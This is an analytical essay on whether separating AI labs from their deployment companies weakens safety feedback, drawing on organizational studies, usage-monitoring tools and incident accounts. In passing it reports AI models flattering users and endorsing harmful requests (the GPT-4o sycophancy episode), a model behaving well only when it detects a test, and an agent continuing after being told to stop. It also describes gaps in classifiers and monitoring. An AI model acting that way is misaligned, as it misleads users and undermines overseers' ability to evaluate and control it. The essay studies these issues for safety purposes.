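### Builders who also run the software

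Many software companies have moved towards having the same engineers build and run a service, under the slogan "you build it, you run it". This is the opposite of separating deployment from research, so a good comparison of companies that do and don't do this would be very useful. Recent work offers opinions and partial evidence more than measurements.

In *Overcoming Challenges in Agile and DevOps Integration* (2026), practitioners who had combined development with operations said that making developers responsible for running their software improved its quality, because the developers paid more attention to how it would behave in use. One advised companies to "let developers deal with what happens in production". These practitioners might be inclined to defend a practice they had adopted, and the study did not compare failure rates.

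*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) shows why such a comparison is hard to make with ordinary company data. Its eight on-call engineers handled failures in an online reporting service, and all of them came from the team that had built it. This was the company's usual policy, so there was no separate operations group to compare them with.

In the same study, the company expected on-call engineers to update its written instructions after each incident, but it did not enforce this, and the task had lower priority than stopping active failures. Lessons can evidently go unrecorded even when the person fixing a failure also built the system. This fits what Tucker and Edmondson saw among nurses.

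Other recent work suggests that the best structure varies with the product. *Organizing for Software Product Development* (Hahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers team structure together with product complexity and coordination between teams. *Designing Better Software Teams*, a summary from NUS Computing at the National University of Singapore, concludes that no single structure suits every company. Broad teams that keep related work together do better when a product is complex and coordination is difficult. Narrower, more specialized teams can work well when the product is simpler and the company has good ways to coordinate.

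On that view, a lab could reasonably hand over simple deployments and keep the ones where failures have several interacting causes, even when those deployments are familiar.

### Why none of this isolates a corporate split

Companies choose their structure for reasons that also affect quality. If DeployCo's projects had fewer failures than those of OpenAI's in-house group, the reason could be that DeployCo gets the familiar projects. A lab could also bias the comparison against the separate company by sending it the most troublesome customers because it has more engineers to spare. Researchers usually adjust for known differences between the groups, but they can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

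Adjusting for other factors can also remove part of the effect being studied. Bird and colleagues describe a study by Herbsleb and Mockus of change requests at the telecommunications company Lucent. Requests handled at one site took 5 days on average, while those involving several sites took 12.7. After Herbsleb and Mockus adjusted for the number of people involved, the size of the change and a few other factors, distance no longer made a significant difference. Perhaps large changes need more people, wherever those people sit. But if dividing the work adds people to each request, and the extra people cause the delay, then holding their number constant hides that effect of the division. A split between a lab and its deployment company could cause delay in the same way, since every added handover brings in somebody new.

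Another problem is that the outcomes studied, such as failures after release, warranty repairs and the cost of a pizza, are at best indirect measures of whether a designer received a report about possible harm. A common measure of engineering quality could even improve because reports were getting lost. *EngThrive* (2026) describes dividing the number of completed code changes by the number of recorded incidents. Suppose a team completes 400 changes and records 20 incidents, for a score of 20. If a split then keeps half the incidents from being recorded, the score doubles to 40 although the software is no better. *EngThrive* presents the ratio more as a measure of disruption to developers than of quality for customers, but a manager who sees it on a dashboard might forget the distinction.

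Two other lines of research avoid some of these problems but have their own limits. Simulations of semi-separate groups can isolate the effect of a boundary between groups, but only under the assumptions their builders choose. Studies of compulsory and voluntary recalls examine safety more directly.

A lab could use its own records to estimate the effect of separation when some customers move to a deployment company and others stay with the in-house group. It would compare how the share of patched failures that reach the designers changes in each group. Suppose the share falls from 20% to 12% among customers who moved and from 20% to 17% among those who stayed. The share would probably have fallen by 3 percentage points without the move, so the estimated effect is (12 − 20) − (17 − 20) = −5 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the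 same way, which is doubtful when the lab decides who moves.

Choosing by lottery among similar new projects would remove that doubt. If designers normally hear about 20% of patched failures, a lab would need roughly 330 patched failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 12% at the usual significance level. It would need more if a few customers supplied most of the failures. Engineers patch small faults often, so a deployment company with several hundred engineers could probably collect that many in a few months. Patches for faults that could cause serious harm would take much longer to collect, and a result based mostly on small faults might not apply to serious ones.

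## When can separation help safety?

Such a trial might also find that separation helps. Separate groups may think of a wider range of solutions, and the people who train a model may benefit from being less exposed to what customers like. A large deployment company also sees more workplaces than a research group could, and its engineers have less reason to defend the model because they did not build it. Most of the evidence for these arguments comes from simulations or studies of commercial success. The exception is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was a safety failure at an AI lab.

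### Groups that think differently

The classic argument for keeping some distance between people comes from organization theorist James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March distinguished exploitation, using and refining what an organization already knows, from exploration, searching for something better. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so people who learn from results tend to do more of it, even when a better approach exists. Much customer feedback encourages exploitation. A researcher who hears from bank engineers every day could spend a year improving how the agent handles bank files and never start a slower project on why the model overlooks things.

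March simulated an organization of 50 people who started with random beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. The organization's official beliefs started out blank. In each round, people adopted some of the official beliefs, and the organization updated its beliefs to match the majority view among the people who were more often right. Eventually everyone agreed, sometimes on things that were false, and learning stopped. When people adopted the official beliefs quickly, they agreed sooner but knew less, because the organization could learn only from people who still disagreed with it.

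Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, dropped the official beliefs and let people learn from each other, so that they could vary who had contact with whom. Their text describes 280 people, though the appendix lists 1,000. The researchers gave each person six contacts, nearly all within a group of seven, then replaced a chosen share of these links with random links to other groups.

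Everyone starts with random beliefs about 100 facts, arranged in 20 bundles of five. One wrong belief makes a whole bundle worthless:

Score = 5 × (number of bundles in which all five beliefs are right)

In each round, people find the majority view on each fact among their contacts with higher scores. They adopt each of these views with a probability of 30%. The simulation ends when beliefs stop changing.

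Final scores, averaged over 100 runs, were highest when about 10% of links crossed between groups. With more crossing links, people learned faster but settled on worse answers because they became alike too soon. The average score was only about 36.7 out of 100 when everyone had contact with everyone else, and close to zero when the groups had no contact.

Complete isolation does so badly partly because an isolated group usually has nobody to learn the right answer from, although someone elsewhere in the organization probably knows it. A random belief is equally likely to be right, wrong or blank, so a person starts with all five beliefs in a given bundle right with a probability of (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. The chance that at least one person has that bundle right is about 3% in a group of seven, but about 68% among the organization's 280 people.

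*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, the version published in 2010, found that moderate contact between groups also worked best across different levels of problem difficulty, staff turnover and environmental change. This supports partial separation, but not a deployment company that has almost no contact with the lab.

### What the simulations leave out

In both simulations, people's scores are accurate and immediately available, so nobody has to notice a failure or decide whether to report it. March states that neither the individuals nor the organization in his model "experience reality", and that they learn only from each other's beliefs. A deployment engineer is useful to a lab mainly because they see what happens in real use, such as the agent approving the wrong client. The simulations are therefore better evidence about how to search for a remedy than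 about how to find out that one is needed.

The people in Fang and colleagues' simulation also learn only by copying. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, added collaboration, in which people with different skills suggest what they would try next in a colleague's position. They simulated groups of 16 looking for the best solution to a problem with many tempting but inferior ones. When members only copied, groups did better if each member had contact with one or two neighbours than if everyone had contact with everyone. The reverse was true when members only collaborated.

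The engineer and the designers need to work together to diagnose the wrong approvals at the bank, because neither side has an answer for the other to copy. More contact would probably help them, even if it would harm a group of researchers each working on a different long-term idea.

The benefits of partial separation can also take longer to appear. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports eight trials with 180 data scientists, who built statistical models over 15 rounds. In each trial, members of one group could see the best solutions found by anyone in the group, while members of the other could see only those of four neighbours. After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better, but the groups with less contact found the better solution in all eight trials, by 20% on average.

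A company designing next year's product can wait for a better answer. But if its current model is letting the wrong clients into banks, it needs a reasonable fix quickly and can keep looking for a better one afterwards.

Contact does not guarantee that people share what only they know. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of this research, finds mixed support for the benefits of temporary diversity. In one experiment it describes, students each received different information before choosing a candidate from a pool, and most discussed only what others in the group had already mentioned. Similarly, if only one engineer at a joint meeting knows about the wrong approvals, that engineer might never mention them.

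### Separate units with shared leadership

Management researchers have studied structural ambidexterity, an arrangement that resembles partial separation. A company puts new and established work in separate units, each with its own staff and methods, and links them through its senior managers. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) examined 35 attempts at breakthrough products or services in 15 business units.

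| How the company organized the attempt | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate unit, joined to the rest through senior management | 15 | More than 90% |
| Within the existing departments | 7 | About 25% |
| Cross-functional team outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent unit outside both the organization and its management hierarchy | 4 | None |

Separate units did well when they were connected at the top of the organization, while the four independent units all failed. But four units are too few to be conclusive. Even if such units normally succeeded half the time, all four would fail about one time in 16 (0.5⁴).

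USA Today tried both kinds of separation. In 1995 it set up its online news service on a different floor, with staff from outside the paper. The service made a small profit but grew slowly, because the newspaper's managers saw it as a competitor and had little reason to help. The head of the online service wanted to split it off completely. The publisher, Tom Curley, instead kept the units separate but had their leaders meet every day. He also replaced bonuses tied to each unit's results with a shared bonus, and made willingness to share stories count towards pay and promotion.

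Under a similar arrangement at OpenAI, DeployCo's leaders would regularly take part in decisions about the models, and some of the bonuses at both companies would depend on the same results. There appears to be no public information on whether OpenAI does either. DeployCo has its own management, but OpenAI controls it, so it falls between the separate units that succeeded and the independent ones that failed.

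Regular contact between separate units may matter more than shared bonuses for their managers. In *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* (2009), Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues surveyed the heads of 230 firms twice, a year apart. Firms with more distinct units reported more innovation overall, counting both new products and improvements to old ones. The benefit seemed to come through joint teams, liaison staff and senior managers who worked well together, but not through managers' shared bonuses.

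Both studies measured commercial outcomes. O'Reilly and Tushman counted an attempt as successful if it sold well or put new knowledge to practical use, and Jansen and colleagues relied on executives' own ratings of innovation. A company could score well on either measure while harmful failures went unreported. The studies suggest that separate units can share useful knowledge if managers work at it, but people find it harder to report a colleague's mistake than to share good news.

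### The update that flattered its users

The GPT-4o update shows why designers might want protection from commercial signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, late in training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

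An invented example shows how changes that seem safe separately can cause trouble together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer's lead is:

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training favours the honest answer as long as w is below one third, so a change that raises w from zero to 20% looks harmless, and so does another of the same size. Together they raise w to 40%, and training begins to favour flattery.

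Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results despite the testers' unease and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

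This was a safety failure as well as an irritating change of tone. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

Close contact with users helped cause this failure, but it also exposed the problem within days. The effect depended on what users told the company. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, and people often like to hear that they are right, whereas a complaint that the model praised a dangerous plan describes a fault that designers can investigate. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is the danger March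 described.

The same thing could happen at the bank. Staff might give a thumbs-down whenever the agent stops to ask for a co-owner's documents, and a thumbs-up when it closes the file without trouble. If the lab trained on those ratings, the model would probably overlook more co-owners. A report of one wrong approval would instead push the designers to make the model overlook fewer.

A separate deployment company would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure. The ratings came directly from ChatGPT, not through deployment engineers, so OpenAI could have trained on them no matter who employed those engineers. Too much distance between research and pre-launch checks within OpenAI also contributed. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's views back, but the checks did not yet include their work.

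A better reason for a split is to shield model training from pressure by large customers. If a bank wants an agent that asks fewer questions, OpenAI's in-house engineers can take that request fairly directly to the people who train the model. An engineer at a separate company might instead change only that bank's agent, leaving other customers with a more careful model. This benefit is plausible, but no study seems to have measured it. It also depends on the engineer telling requests apart from evidence of harm.

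### More workplaces to compare

Some failures appear only when people use a model in ways its designers did not plan for. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the episode was that more people were seeking deeply personal advice from its model than a year earlier. A deployment company with engineers in hundreds of businesses is likely to find unplanned workplace uses that a small research group would miss.

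The company can also compare customers to diagnose failures. Suppose it has built the same agent for 40 banks, and half of them use an ownership register that sometimes rejects queries. If the agent overlooks co-owners about equally often at all 40, the model is probably the cause. If it overlooks them only at the banks that use the register, the register is the more likely cause.

A separate deployment company could make up for passing on a smaller share of failures by reaching more customers. Suppose each customer has one harmful failure a year. An in-house group with 30 customers that passes on 20% of failures would report six to the designers. A deployment company with 300 customers that passes on only 5% would report 15. The designers would learn more from the deployment company, but 285 failures a year would go unreported instead of 24.

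However, the advantage comes from size, and a lab could hire the same engineers itself. It favours a separate company only if outside investors fund growth that the lab could not or would not have funded. The engineers also need customers' permission to compare cases, and they must describe failures in similar terms.

DeployCo's engineers also need researchers to take them seriously. *Knowledge Flows Within Multinational Corporations* (2008) found that knowledge usually moved between units with a reputation for being highly capable, while an isolated minority of subsidiaries rarely shared any. The isolated subsidiaries also performed worse than the others, though their poor performance may have been why nobody consulted them. Researchers who see DeployCo's engineers as mere installers may ignore the best evidence of how the product fails.

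### People who did not build the model

Designers can find it hard to believe that their own work is at fault, like the engineer who blamed the robot arm's users. Someone who did not build the model has less to defend and may see it differently. For example, Ode's engineers also use rival models, so they might notice odd behaviour that Anthropic's staff consider normal.

March's simulation gives some support for bringing in outsiders. In one version, each fact had a 2% chance of changing in every round. With a fixed group of people, the official beliefs became more accurate for a while, then less accurate until they were no better than chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody noticed the facts had changed. When newcomers replaced about 10% of people in each round, the official beliefs stayed moderately accurate.

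The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because some of them happened to be right about things everyone else had wrong. March notes that much of this benefit would disappear if an organization recruited people who already shared its views. A lab could also lose this benefit by training every deployment engineer to think about the model as its designers do.

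But independent judgement does little good without influence. OpenAI's expert testers were insiders, experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for model behaviour well. Some sensed a problem with GPT-4o, but their doubts didn't carry enough weight to delay the launch. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when its other measurements look good. A deployment engineer in a separate company may be freer to criticize a model but have less influence over its release.

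Deployment engineers have conflicts of interest too. Their company earns money from successful deployments, so they have a reason to stay quiet about failures. They also build much of the system around the model, so they may be more willing to blame the model than to admit that their own instructions to the agent were unclear. Designers who know this may discount the engineers' reports, including the accurate ones. An outside body that collected reports would have less of a stake in either explanation.

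March's results suggest another problem with incentives, because people who were slow to adopt the official view contributed most of the improvement, but most of the benefit went to those who adopted it quickly. An engineer who keeps questioning a model everyone else has accepted may help the lab and all its customers, but their own project will probably run late.

### When safety gains as well as the business

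Separation can be good for business in each of these ways without making the model safer. The safety benefit depends on further conditions:

| Reason for separation | What the business may gain | When safety may gain too |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | Better products in the long run | The designers already know about the failure, and customers have protection while several groups look for a remedy |
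| Protection from commercial signals | Time for research that pays off later | Engineers hold back customers' preferences but pass on evidence of harm |
| Reach | More customers and revenue | Outside money pays for engineers the lab would not have hired, and they can compare failures across customers |
| Independence | More honest advice about which model to use | Engineers lose nothing by reporting a fault, and someone who can delay a release has to consider it |

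The condition on commercial signals may be the hardest to meet, because one message can contain both a preference and evidence of harm. A bank that complains that its agent constantly asks questions may have found a real fault, such as the agent requesting documents it already has. The bank may also be asking the engineer to remove the check that catches co-owners. To tell which, the engineer has to look at the files behind the complaint and know the bank's rules, and may need to ask a designer why the model keeps asking.

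## What can an AI lab see of its models in use?

An engineer at the bank can open the files behind a complaint, but the people who train the model usually cannot. They can learn of failures in other ways, most of which don't involve a deployment engineer. These channels give labs a fairly good view of the public's chats with a model but a poor view of business use. If they worked well for business customers too, it would matter little which company employed the engineer.

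### Logs, classifiers and who may read them

Both labs run classifiers on their traffic. These are programs, often language models themselves, that estimate whether an exchange breaks the lab's rules. They work the same way no matter who set up the customer's system, so a corporate split would leave them in place.

Classifiers miss some of what they are meant to catch. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a Claude model that rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Across groups of similar conversations, the two broadly agreed (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless requests, including help with job applications and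 the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so some of these disagreements may be the model's errors.

These classifiers screen for misuse by users, but some newer monitoring may also catch a few failures by the model. OpenAI cites an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop as a reason for its systems to examine related exchanges together. Unlike the bank's wrong approvals, that failure is visible in a log.

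Even when a lab stores a conversation, its staff may not be free to read it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since June 2026, including for most customers who previously had zero data retention. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A few approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it for potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records every access. These limits are reasonable protection for customers, but they mean that unflagged conversations will probably go unread, and the wrong approvals would be among them.

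### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could learn from conversations without reading them. A Claude model briefly describes each conversation, for example by stating the user's task, and leaves out private details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and then groups them using k-means, a standard method. A model writes a title and summary for each group, and a further check removes any summary that still contains private information. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category such as writing assistance and work down to particular tasks.

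Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed those topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio's advantage over a classifier is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. In one case, it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed. Anthropic also used Clio after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because it could not foresee everything that might go wrong. In safety work like this, a few authorized staff can trace the results back to individual accounts.

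Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when it could have serious consequences. In ordinary runs, Clio discards small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone might extract private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a group. A fault that appeared in 20 conversations out of a million would fall below that limit.

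Safety runs keep the small groups, but the wrong approvals would still be hard to find. Clio usually groups conversations by what the user wanted, and the bank wants the same thing from every client check, so the right and wrong approvals would end up in one group with an accurate, unremarkable title.

Clio's published results also leave out business customers. Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations on some traffic from businesses that connect to its models directly, but excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements.

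### Past conversations as tests for a new model

OpenAI described an early form of its method for replaying past ChatGPT conversations in late 2025, as "production evaluations". Its successor, deployment simulation, has five steps, which Williams and colleagues set out:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent user messages along with the conversation that led up to each one. It strips out identifying details and discards everything that followed the message.
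2. The new model writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. OpenAI adds any it finds to its list, fixes the instructions for a model that grades replies, and counts how often each misbehaviour occurs. These rates are its predictions.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviours in real conversations, which shows how accurate the predictions were.

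The researchers measure accuracy by how many times too high or too low a prediction is:

Error = the larger of (predicted rate ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ predicted rate)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, where 1 is a perfect prediction. If a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. The prediction for the calculator fault in GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of about 21.

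Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the frequency of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing test did so in 7.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the old model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 misbehaviours, but no better on average. It did best where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. A lab most needs warning of these larger changes, so the simulation still seems worth the effort.

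Another benefit of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of traditional tests. A model that behaved well only when it detected signs of a test could pass traditional tests and still cause harm in use.

All of this could continue unchanged after a split, because the conversations come from ChatGPT and the work happens inside the lab. The main limit is that the method can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one example (1 − e^−0.1).

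### When a customer's traffic is out of reach

The fault at the bank affects a few files in every thousand, which is common by this standard. But the study by Williams and colleagues left out business traffic, so the fault could appear in its data only if ChatGPT users asked for similar work.

Suppose that one ChatGPT conversation in 100,000 asks the model to check who owns a company, and that the model overlooks a co-owner in 3 of every 1,000 such checks. The fault would occur in 3 of every 100 million conversations. The 1.3 million conversations that OpenAI analysed would have roughly a 4% chance of including even one case. If OpenAI could replay 10,000 of the bank's files, it could expect to find the fault in 30 of them.

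Williams and colleagues measured a milder version of this loss. They repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The average error rose from 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat simulation is still useful, but both collections contain only conversations between people and an assistant. Nobody appears to have measured how well public chats predict the behaviour of an agent that works through a bank's files, where the loss is probably much larger.

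Several barriers keep business traffic out of these tests, and none of them depends on who employs the deployment engineers. OpenAI does not use data from its business interface to train or improve its models unless the customer agrees, so it probably can't replay that data as a test either. Customers outside the United States may also need zero data retention, or a similar control, for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a Canadian bank that wants OpenAI to store its data in Canada first needs approval for a control that keeps its content out of the abuse-monitoring logs.

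OpenAI can withdraw these protections for a particular model and customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then review content that a classifier flags as a possible rule violation. This lets OpenAI see some suspected misuse again, but not the model's ordinary mistakes.

Selling models through a cloud provider also limits what a lab can see, because Google, like Amazon, keeps the retained data itself. Customers can also refuse retention. InfoQ (2026) describes a setting that blocks it across all of a company's Amazon accounts, except for approved uses. An engineer at a company that uses this setting might first have to persuade the security department before the lab could see a failure.

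Labs also face commercial pressure to see less of how customers use their models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day retention rule with OpenAI's plan to serve its most advanced models without keeping customers' data. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and does not require Anthropic employees to review anything. Anthropic had consulted every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide, and many customers had said they found retention hard to accept.

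If the lab cannot have the bank's files, it can test the model at the bank, which keeps its own records regardless of what the vendor stores. An engineer on site could run several thousand old files through a new model, ask the bank's specialists to check the results, and send the lab only the error rate and an invented example of the mistake. But this requires someone at the bank to build the test. As data rules become stricter, labs will depend more on deployment engineers to learn about business use, and separating deployment from research will do more damage if it discourages those engineers from reporting.

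### Complaints, and a month of bad answers

Users sometimes notice faults that a lab's own checks miss. Anthropic's account of three faults in August and September 2025 shows that a lab can take a long time to act on users' complaints, even when no deployment company is involved.

On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Users soon complained of worse answers, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Changes on August 25 and 26 introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could remove the most likely next word from the model's options.

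On August 29, a routine change to how servers shared work caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began investigating in late August and started deploying a fix on September 4, 30 days after the routing error began.

Anthropic's standard tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users' complaints seemed to contradict each other because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules further slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those that nobody had reported as feedback.

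A complaint that includes the conversation therefore alerts the lab and gives engineers an example to examine. A rating alone is much less useful, as the GPT-4o episode showed. A member of the public can send the conversation by pressing a button, but a bank employee would usually need permission to send a client's file outside the company. The deployment engineer may be the only person who can get that permission or describe the failure without the confidential details.

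A workaround inside the lab also hid one of the three faults for eight months, even though the engineers who wrote it worked for the company that could fix the fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the model sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a patch. They removed the patch in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and its removal exposed a deeper fault.

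Anthropic evidently received some technical measurements from the cloud services that resold its models, because it could report that misrouting had peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's service. When Anthropic published its account, the fix had reached its own platforms and Google's but had not fully reached Bedrock.

These faults affected many people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A harmful fault at a few dozen banks would produce far fewer complaints, which might never stand out from the other complaints a lab receives.

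### Studies by outside researchers

Outside researchers may ask questions that a lab has not thought of. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three groups study its usage data with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations and was free to publish results that Anthropic might not like. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. This suggests that a mistake by the model could often do real damage.

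The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages, never the conversations themselves. Anthropic notes that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

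A study of this kind can show that people rely on a model for serious work, but it is unlikely to reveal the one approval that went wrong. It also does not cover the bank. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the data came only from consumer plans, not from Anthropic's team, enterprise or developer services. A deployment company has no part in these studies, so a split would not affect them.

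### Reports from customers' sites

The best evidence that deployment engineers can change a model comes from OpenAI and concerns performance. The engineers in Japan who sent the COBOL-to-Java request could be so specific partly because they worked alongside the customer. Ojstersek reports that engineers in Japan spend around 80% of their time with customers, against a general guideline of 50%, and that an engineer on this project might spend a whole day with the customer's payments team. He does not say whether the model improved as a result.

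Jarvis described a telecommunications case with a clearer outcome in OpenAI's October 2026 article *What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI* (translated into Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *在OpenAI当FDE是什么体验？*). A large telecom company wanted an AI agent to answer customer-service calls, which made up about 90% of its support work. OpenAI's model scored about 60% on the test that mattered most for deciding whether the agent was ready. The model needed to get better at following instructions and operating the company's software.

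The deployment engineers told the customer this and brought in OpenAI's researchers. The engineers and the customer defined what the model had to do, and the researchers supplied new versions to test against those requirements. Over six months the score rose to 80% and then above 90%. OpenAI now uses the resulting voice model for other customers.

This is OpenAI's own account of a success, and it doesn't name the customer or the test, but it describes every step from a failure at a customer's site to a changed model. It also suggests why the process worked. The customer was willing to invest in a problem the model could not yet solve, and everyone could use a shared test to see whether the model was improving. The researchers had also committed to the project, so the engineers did not have to compete for their attention each time they had a new report.

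In another project, OpenAI's engineers removed about 90% of the custom code they had written for a semiconductor company after its coding tool, Codex, improved. A lab could learn a lot about each new model by checking how much of that kind of code is still necessary, and which parts. The bank's extra rule is also custom code, and if nobody recorded the reason for it, a later engineer might delete it while the model still overlooks co-owners.

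After a split, the lab would still gather some field reports itself. OpenAI has advertised for "early access" deployment engineers, who run customer trials, turn customers' experience into feedback for research, and help inform launch decisions. Such trials can catch failures before a general release, but only those that occur among participating customers during the trial.

### A safety finding that changed a model

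The best-documented example of a safety problem found in use comes from consumer conversations. Anthropic sampled one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. It used another classifier to detect sycophancy, based on criteria such as whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise was proportionate to the merit of an idea. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (as quoted in Willison, 2026).

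Anthropic used what it had learned to create training data on relationship guidance for two new models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on that subject, and it also improved in other areas. The comparison used real conversations in which Claude had already been sycophantic, so it does not measure the rate in everyday use. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things may have changed between the two models.

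Anthropic found a harmful pattern and retrained a model in response without involving deployment engineers. This suggests that a lab can still learn about some safety problems after a split. But the pattern was common and visible in the text, and the conversations came from people whose data Anthropic could analyse. None of this is true of the wrong approvals at the bank.

Even within one company, connecting research on how people use models to model training seems to have taken deliberate work. In posts that PulseAugur collected, Anthropic described the study as part of "a loop we're working to close" between its societal-impacts research and model training.

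No lab appears to have published an equally detailed case in which an engineer at a customer's site reported a safety failure and the lab then changed the model. Such cases may exist but remain confidential, since few banks would want the publicity. Another possible reason is that harmful failures are rarely measured by a score like the telecom company's. The engineer at the bank could create a score by building a test from client files, but 500 ordinary files would probably contain only one or two failures. The test would need many files with shared ownership, and only someone who already suspected where the problem was would know to choose them.

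### Which signals depend on the deployment company

The table describes a split in which the lab keeps its consumer products and research staff, and only work at customers' sites moves to the new company.

| Signal | Effect of a split | What it can tell the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer conversations, including summaries and replay tests | Survives | Common failures that are visible in the text |
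| Ratings and complaints from the public | Survives | Faults that many people notice, though diagnosis may take weeks |
| Automated misuse flags | Survives where the lab receives them | Suspected misuse, sometimes only its type and severity |
| Outside studies of consumer use | Survives | Broad patterns the lab had not thought to look for |
| Early-access trials run by the lab | Survives | Failures at selected customers before general release |
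| Engineers' reports from customers' sites | Weakens unless the new company has time and a reason to report | Harmful errors that only someone who knows the customer would recognize |
| Tests built from a customer's own files | Weakens if engineers lose contact with researchers | How often a new model repeats a known failure, without the lab seeing the files |
| Complaints from a customer's staff | Weakens if the new company handles them and does not forward them | Problems that staff notice in daily work |
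| Business content under zero data retention or in the customer's own storage | Already missing | Nothing, unless the customer chooses to share it |
| Business content held by a cloud provider | Already missing in most cases | Some technical measurements, but not what the model said |
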